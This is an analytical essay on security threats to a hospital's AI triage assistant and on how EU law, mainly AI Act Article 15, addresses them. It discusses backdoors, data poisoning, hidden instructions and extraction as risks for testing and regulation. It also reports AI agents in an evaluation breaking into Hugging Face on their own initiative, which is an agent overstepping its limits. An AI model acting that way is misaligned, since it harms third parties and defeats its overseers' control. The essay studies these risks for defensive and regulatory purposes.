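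| The model contains a backdoor | 1 × 4 = 4 | Records of the training data and components | Plant a harmless trigger in a trial data set and see whether the supplier finds it |
| The assistant reveals a training letter | 1 × 3 = 3 | Names removed before training, and short answers | Train a trial copy on invented letters and try to extract them |

The hospital can estimate the likelihood of accidents by counting past cases. It has no such record for most attacks, so it has to consider what an attacker would gain and what resources the attack would take. According to Bitkom, evasion is easier when anyone can query the service, while training data of unknown origin and continuous learning make poisoning easier. In rating an attack, the hospital should assume that the attacker knows which defences it uses. Berghoff and colleagues take this principle from cryptography, where it goes back to Kerckhoffs.

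The multiplication is crude. A threat with a score of 8 isn't twice as bad as one with a score of 4, and the backdoor, which could kill somebody, ranks below the stolen password. The hospital should therefore have a control for every threat with a harm score of 4, whatever its total score.

The tests don't all prove equally much. If the assistant wrongly gave a level to 1 per cent of damaged referrals, the probability that 300 randomly chosen ones would all pass is

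$$0.99^{300}\approx4.9\%.$$

So if all 300 pass, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Testing 300 forged letters gives no similar bound, because a real attacker doesn't choose letters at random from the ones the testers wrote. The hospital can conclude only that these testers didn't get through with the time and knowledge they had.

The assessment also goes out of date. If the hospital lets the assistant order medication, a hidden instruction that used to delay other patients by an hour could now poison someone. The hospital should repeat the ratings whenever it adds a tool, changes the model or hears of a new attack.

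### When the system itself oversteps

All eight threats in the table start with an accident or an attacker, in line with the German definition of 2020. But an agent can also exceed its authority while pursuing its assigned task, even if nobody has tampered with it and its input is ordinary. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No outsider had manipulated them into doing so, and a coordinated break-in is hard to describe as an accident.

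Putting such a case under "chance errors" would mislead whoever has to plan for it, because an agent, unlike a chance error, may try one route after another until something works. The hospital would do better to add a row in which the assistant itself is the attacker, with the rights and passwords it already has. Access limits, isolation and separate backups still help, because they work regardless of why a command was issued, but a defence that only searches incoming letters for hostile instructions would find nothing.

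## What EU law now requires

A hospital can adopt all these controls voluntarily, but in 2020 the German government wanted the law to make suppliers provide security. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains binding security requirements for high-risk AI systems. These requirements don't apply yet, and the level of protection required is still unsettled.

Most of the duties fall on the "provider" of a system, which for the referral assistant is the supplier. The hospital is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

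### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The central provision is Article 15, quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity, which is at least as hard to measure.

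Under paragraph 3, the supplier must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use it gives the hospital. Article 13 requires those instructions to also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which the supplier has tested the system.

Paragraph 4 deals with accidents and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from contact with people or other systems. The supplier may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A letter about a disease absent from the training data contains no error, so the White Paper's wording probably did not cover it. The Act comes closer because Recital 75, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, also refers to unexpected situations, as Tamponi and colleagues note.

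Under the same paragraph, the supplier of a system that keeps learning after its sale must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, feedback loops that could produce biased results. Suppose the assistant puts most back pain at level 5, busy nurses confirm the proposals, and the supplier trains the next version on the confirmed levels. The model's own proposals have become its training labels, so the next version will be more confident without being any better.

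Paragraph 5 deals with attacks. Systems must be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" exploit a weakness to change what the system is used for, what it puts out or how well it performs. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which corrupts pre-trained components such as a bought-in language model
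- adversarial examples and other inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The list covers most of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated, but the first sentence fits some of them badly. An attacker who extracts a patient's letter from the model doesn't alter its outputs or performance. Only the list mentions confidentiality, and because it is qualified by "where appropriate", a supplier could argue that protection isn't required. It is also unclear whether an employee who poisons the supplier's data is a "third party", although excluding him would be odd, since the list includes data poisoning.

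The list of attacks in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act doesn't name hidden instructions. It does include inputs designed to cause a model "to make a mistake", which should cover them, although a lawyer could argue that a model that follows an instruction perfectly hasn't made a mistake.

Ordinary IT security also matters under the Act. Recital 76, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to attacks on the underlying computer systems as well as on training data and models. A supplier with a well-hardened model on an unprotected server would therefore struggle to claim an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

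### Whether accidents and attacks belong together

The German government had grouped chance errors and targeted manipulation under information security. The Act covers chance errors under robustness (paragraph 4) and targeted manipulation under cybersecurity (paragraph 5). In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck match paragraph 4 with what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. They conclude that both require resilience against disruptions of performance.

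A test report headed "adversarial robustness" belongs with the evidence on cybersecurity, although the term may lead engineers to file it under robustness.

The law covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs, which is useful because they need different tests. If one requirement covered both, a supplier could test the assistant on a thousand blurred ECGs, report 99 per cent success and imply that it also withstands attacks. With separate paragraphs, an assessor can ask for a test against attacks as well.

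The German arrangement suits the hospital better because staff often can't tell an accident from an attack, and the same fallback procedure and access limits help with both. If a supplier has separate robustness and security teams, they may both overlook a sticker that someone put on a road sign as a joke.

On balance, the Act's arrangement seems better for testing, and it loses little coverage. The same supplier has to meet both paragraphs, so nobody has to classify a failure before the law applies to it. Article 9 also requires the supplier to manage the system's risks as a whole, so accidental bad inputs and deliberate manipulation are considered together during risk management, where the German definition is most useful.

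The split between accidental bad inputs and deliberate manipulation causes trouble with AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Employees got it to give them steep discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, an improved version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

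Paragraph 4 probably fits this case best because it refers to interaction with people. These customers were entitled to talk to the agent, so they were hardly "unauthorised third parties", although what they wrote wasn't an error or a fault in the usual sense either. Which paragraph applies doesn't matter for a vending machine, because it isn't a high-risk system, but it would matter for a hospital agent that patients could talk into giving them an earlier appointment.

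Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem is more general. In their view, lawmakers assumed that an AI system has clear limits when it goes into use and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Neither assumption holds for an agent that chooses its own steps and tools. They find that accuracy, consistency and robustness are all poor measures of an agent's performance, though robustness is the least bad of the three.

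### How much is "appropriate"?

Article 15 contains no thresholds. It doesn't specify how many wrong levels are acceptable, which kinds of damage the supplier must test, or what level of attacker skill and funding the assistant must withstand. The German government had left the same questions open when it asked for a "high" standard.

"As resilient as possible" sounds stricter than "appropriate" but is no clearer. A supplier could nearly always make the assistant a little more resilient by running a second model or employing more testers, so taken literally, the phrase would require suppliers to keep improving it indefinitely. An authority will presumably accept some limit on cost, but the article doesn't specify one. Paragraph 5 requires systems to be "resilient" without adding "as possible". Since no known method makes a large model resistant to every attack, this requirement only makes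 sense if "appropriate" in paragraph 1 also limits paragraph 5.

Accuracy and resistance to attack can also conflict, and the Act demands an appropriate level of both without ranking them.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that nobody can assess robustness without first specifying what has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). Accuracy may be the wrong thing to keep stable. In their example of a filter that selects harmless videos for children, it is better to leave out some good videos than to let a bad one through. A shop that wants to detect thieves may instead accept some false alarms in order to miss fewer thieves. The referral assistant resembles the shop, since overlooking a heart attack is much worse than seeing a healthy man too soon.

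They describe robustness as stability compared with performance under normal conditions. That makes sense, but stability alone can favour the wrong product. Suppose two suppliers report these results:

| | Correct on clear referrals | Correct on damaged referrals | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| Supplier B | 91% | 90% | 1 point |

B's assistant is more stable, but patients are better off with A's whether or not the referral is damaged. A threshold based only on the loss in performance would favour B because its assistant performs worse to begin with. An assessor needs the figures for both intact and damaged referrals, preferably broken down by urgency level.

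Tamponi and colleagues say that the use, the data and the model determine which changes to the input matter. A self-driving car needs protection from deliberately altered signs, but deliberate manipulation may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Testers might try typing errors or a different style for text, and noise or bad weather for images.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a little more specific than Article 15 about what protection is adequate. It bans AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without consent, unless the system isn't meant for this and its supplier has adequate safeguards. According to a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse, taking foreseeable circumvention into account. "Sufficiently" is still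 vague, but a supplier can't meet this test by considering only users who don't try to get around the safeguards. Article 15 would be better with a similar explanation of the protection it requires.

### Standards that are still on their way

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a supplier follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The supplier may meet those requirements another way but then has to show that it has done so.

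The draft standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15 is prEN 18282. ETSI, another European standards body, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. It is a useful checklist in the meantime, but it isn't a listed standard, so a supplier who follows it doesn't gain the legal presumption of conformity.

Tamponi and colleagues found in November 2025 that the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, a technical report on neural networks. The report gives an overview of methods and defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. A planned addition is expected to contain tests and metrics, but also only for neural networks. Many standards cost money, so a small hospital may not be able to read the definition its supplier relies on.

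Tamponi and colleagues propose a general standard for principles and terms, with separate standards for particular fields. A public collection of tests and benchmarks would supplement them, and suppliers could add new methods. A standard for medical triage could then specify bad inputs such as blurred ECGs and incomplete letters, which a general standard would not cover.

This is convincing for robustness, but it has two drawbacks. Writing separate standards for every field would take years when even the general ones are late, and suppliers who help choose the tests have an interest in easy ones. Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar danger in the Act's whole reliance on industry to write standards and codes. A public body such as the BSI would need enough experts to reject weak proposals.

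### The new dates

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification.

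| Kind of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under existing safety law in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The referral assistant may belong in both rows. Annex III includes systems that sort patients in emergency care, and software that helps decide how urgently a patient needs treatment is probably also a medical device. Under the Omnibus, a system in both categories follows the assessment procedure for the product, but it is less clear which date applies, so the supplier would be wise to prepare for 2027. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk might help, but they were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

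A supplier that lawfully sells the first copy of an assistant before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

This could discourage thorough repairs. Suppose the supplier learns in 2029 that the language model inside its assistant has a backdoor. Replacing the model might well count as a significant change, and the supplier would then have to meet every requirement for high-risk systems. Adding a filter for the known trigger would probably not count. The cheaper, weaker repair therefore has a legal advantage, although medical-device law and the threat of damages still give the supplier reasons to replace the model.

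The Omnibus may also narrow Article 15 for products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people equally well. It may limit how particular AI Act duties apply in those areas, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission will then have to decide whether medical-device law deals with poisoned training data as thoroughly as Article 15 does.

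### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, both hardware and software. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to deal with vulnerabilities and provide security updates during a support period.

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap, so a supplier can use one set of evidence for both. A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus repeats it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. A declaration that covers passwords and updates but not data poisoning shouldn't be enough.

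The shortcut applies only to cybersecurity. The supplier still has to show that the system is accurate and can handle blurred photographs, because the law treats accidents separately from attacks.

A recruitment program could use this shortcut, but the referral assistant can't if it is a medical device, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes devices that fall under the EU's medical-device regulation. The supplier then has to prove compliance with Article 15 directly and also meet the security rules for medical devices.

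### The German demands and the final law

| Demand of 2020 | What the law now contains |
|---|---|
| A mandatory high IT-security standard for high-risk systems | A mandatory "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, not yet applicable |
| Security over the whole life cycle | The same, in paragraph 1 of Article 15 |
| Attack detection as part of risk assessment | Measures to detect attacks, where appropriate |
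| Protection from data extraction | Measures against confidentiality attacks, where appropriate |
| Protection from injected corrupting data | Measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate |
| Prompt security updates | No explicit duty in Article 15, but one in the Cyber Resilience Act for the products it covers |
| Duties for operators | Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents |
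| One cybersecurity law for all connectable products | The Cyber Resilience Act, with exceptions for some sectors |

The government got most of what it had asked for, at least on paper. Extraction and poisoning now appear in binding law. As the government's statement requested, the Act also has more than two risk classes (it has four) and requires suppliers to report serious incidents. The main loss is that the Act requires an "appropriate" level of security rather than a "high" one. This allows a lower level where the risk is small, which the government would probably have accepted, but it also gives suppliers more room to dispute what the law requires of them.

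The law does not cover the three classical security goals equally. Paragraph 5 focuses mainly on integrity. Availability has no separate heading, but an attack that slows the assistant down alters its performance, and the suggested ways to achieve robustness include backup plans.

The AI Act closes part of the gap that the German government had seen between the law on selling products and the law on operating them. It now binds both the supplier of an AI system and the hospital that operates it. But it does not explicitly require the hospital to install updates within a certain time. If the hospital delays installing a correction, the easiest way to hold it responsible is through its duty to follow the instructions for use, so the supplier should include a deadline in those instructions.

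The government had also wanted developers to prepare only for recognisable and realistic risks, and the Act's risk-management rules similarly concern foreseeable ones. That needn't excuse weak security tests, because developers can foresee that an attacker will try again after a first attempt fails, even if they can't foresee the exact input he will write.

None of this proves that Germany influenced the wording. The White Paper already included resilience against errors, attacks and manipulation of data, and Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act builds on the work of an EU expert group that had called for technically robust AI. Several governments and companies could have made the same suggestions. Proof would require records of the negotiations in the Council, where the member states' governments meet, showing that Germany proposed a phrase and the others accepted it.

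### The language model inside the assistant

The supplier probably bought the assistant's language model from another company. If that model is among the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, its developer has had its own duties since 2 August 2025. It must evaluate the model with tests that include simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

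Nolte, Rateike and Finck point out that Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, requires cybersecurity but not robustness. A developer could protect a model's parameters from theft and still sell it even though it misreads text with typing errors. Gardhouse and colleagues find that a voluntary code of practice for these models calls for extensive protection against misuse and cyberattacks, while the Act itself contains relatively little about misuse.

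A hospital or supplier therefore shouldn't conclude from a developer's compliance that the model is suitable for sorting patients. The supplier remains responsible for the complete assistant but may lack the information to meet that responsibility. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions that a supplier can use to collect evidence. They deliberately chose a hard case, a recruitment system built on another company's language model. Trade secrets make it difficult to collect evidence about a closed model, and nobody may be able to explain how even an open model reaches its results.

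The Omnibus addresses part of this problem. The supplier and the company that provides the model must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier needs to comply. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Covering free models is sensible in principle, since they can be poisoned as badly as expensive ones, but the developer of a model with a million downloads seems unlikely to sign an agreement with every small company that builds a medical product on it.

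### Supervision in Germany

In February 2026, the German cabinet approved a draft law to implement the AI Act. The draft gives the main supervisory role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy. For AI in medical devices, the Act leaves supervision with the authorities that already check such devices.

Under the AI Act, the BSI mainly supplies security expertise. Its guides aren't binding, but until the standards are ready, authorities will need some reference for deciding what level of cybersecurity is appropriate. The BSI has more direct power over the hospital's other IT because it supervises large hospitals under Germany's version of the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity rules. One incident could therefore concern three authorities, so the hospital should find out in advance which authorities it must notify and what it must tell them.

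### What an assessor of the referral assistant would need

For most uses in Annex III, the supplier checks its own system. Of the systems listed there, the law currently provides for independent assessors only for biometric ones. As a medical device, the referral assistant would normally need an independent assessor, called a notified body, under medical-device law.

Finding a suitable assessor may be difficult. The Omnibus lets bodies already approved under product law assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, until late January 2028, 18 months after the Omnibus entered into force. The duties for medical devices start about six months later, by which time the bodies will also need approval under the AI Act. That approval will specify which technologies they understand, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies, including agents.

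Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, includes yes-or-no questions such as whether the supplier has documented error rates and completed robustness tests. These are a reasonable start, but a supplier with a complete report of terrible results could answer yes to both. For the referral assistant, an assessor would need something closer to this:

| Requirement | Evidence | What might be wrong with it |
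|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Error rates on referrals not used in training, for each urgency level and patient group | A good average hides missed heart attacks |
| Robustness | Results for blurred ECGs, incomplete letters and unfamiliar patients | The supplier tested only the damage it had trained on |
| Redundancy | Records of a morning without the assistant and of a restored backup | The plan exists only on paper |
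| Feedback loops | A sample of referrals that nurses sorted without seeing the proposal | The labels come from nurses who had seen it |
| Poisoning | Origin of the referrals, checksums, and the agreement with the model's developer | The developer gives only a general assurance |
| Altered images and hidden instructions | Attempts, successes and budget of testers who knew the defences, plus a test of every tool call | The testers used a fixed list of old attacks |
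| Confidentiality | Extraction tests on a trial copy, and a list of who can read the logs | The tests cover the model but not the logs |
| Detection and response | An exercise that starts with an alarm and ends with a correction, with times | Nobody reads the alarms |
| Life cycle | New test results for every version of the model | The results belong to last year's version |

Even with all this evidence, the assessor has to decide how certain to be. Suppose the supplier promises that the assistant will give a level to at most 2 per cent of referrals that are too badly damaged to assess. In a test of 300 such referrals, it gives a level to three, or 1 per cent. That is within the limit, but an assistant with a true failure rate of 2 per cent would do at least this well about 15 per cent of the time.

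Article 15 doesn't specify whether a 15 per cent risk of being wrong is acceptable, and two assessors could reasonably disagree. One might approve the assistant because a nurse sees every patient anyway. The other might ask for 1,000 more damaged referrals, which would take the supplier a few weeks. Assessing the evidence on attacks requires even more judgement, since the number of successful attempts depends on the testers' skill. Until a listed standard sets such details, the supplier should write down its own limits before the tests begin and explain to the assessor why it chose them.
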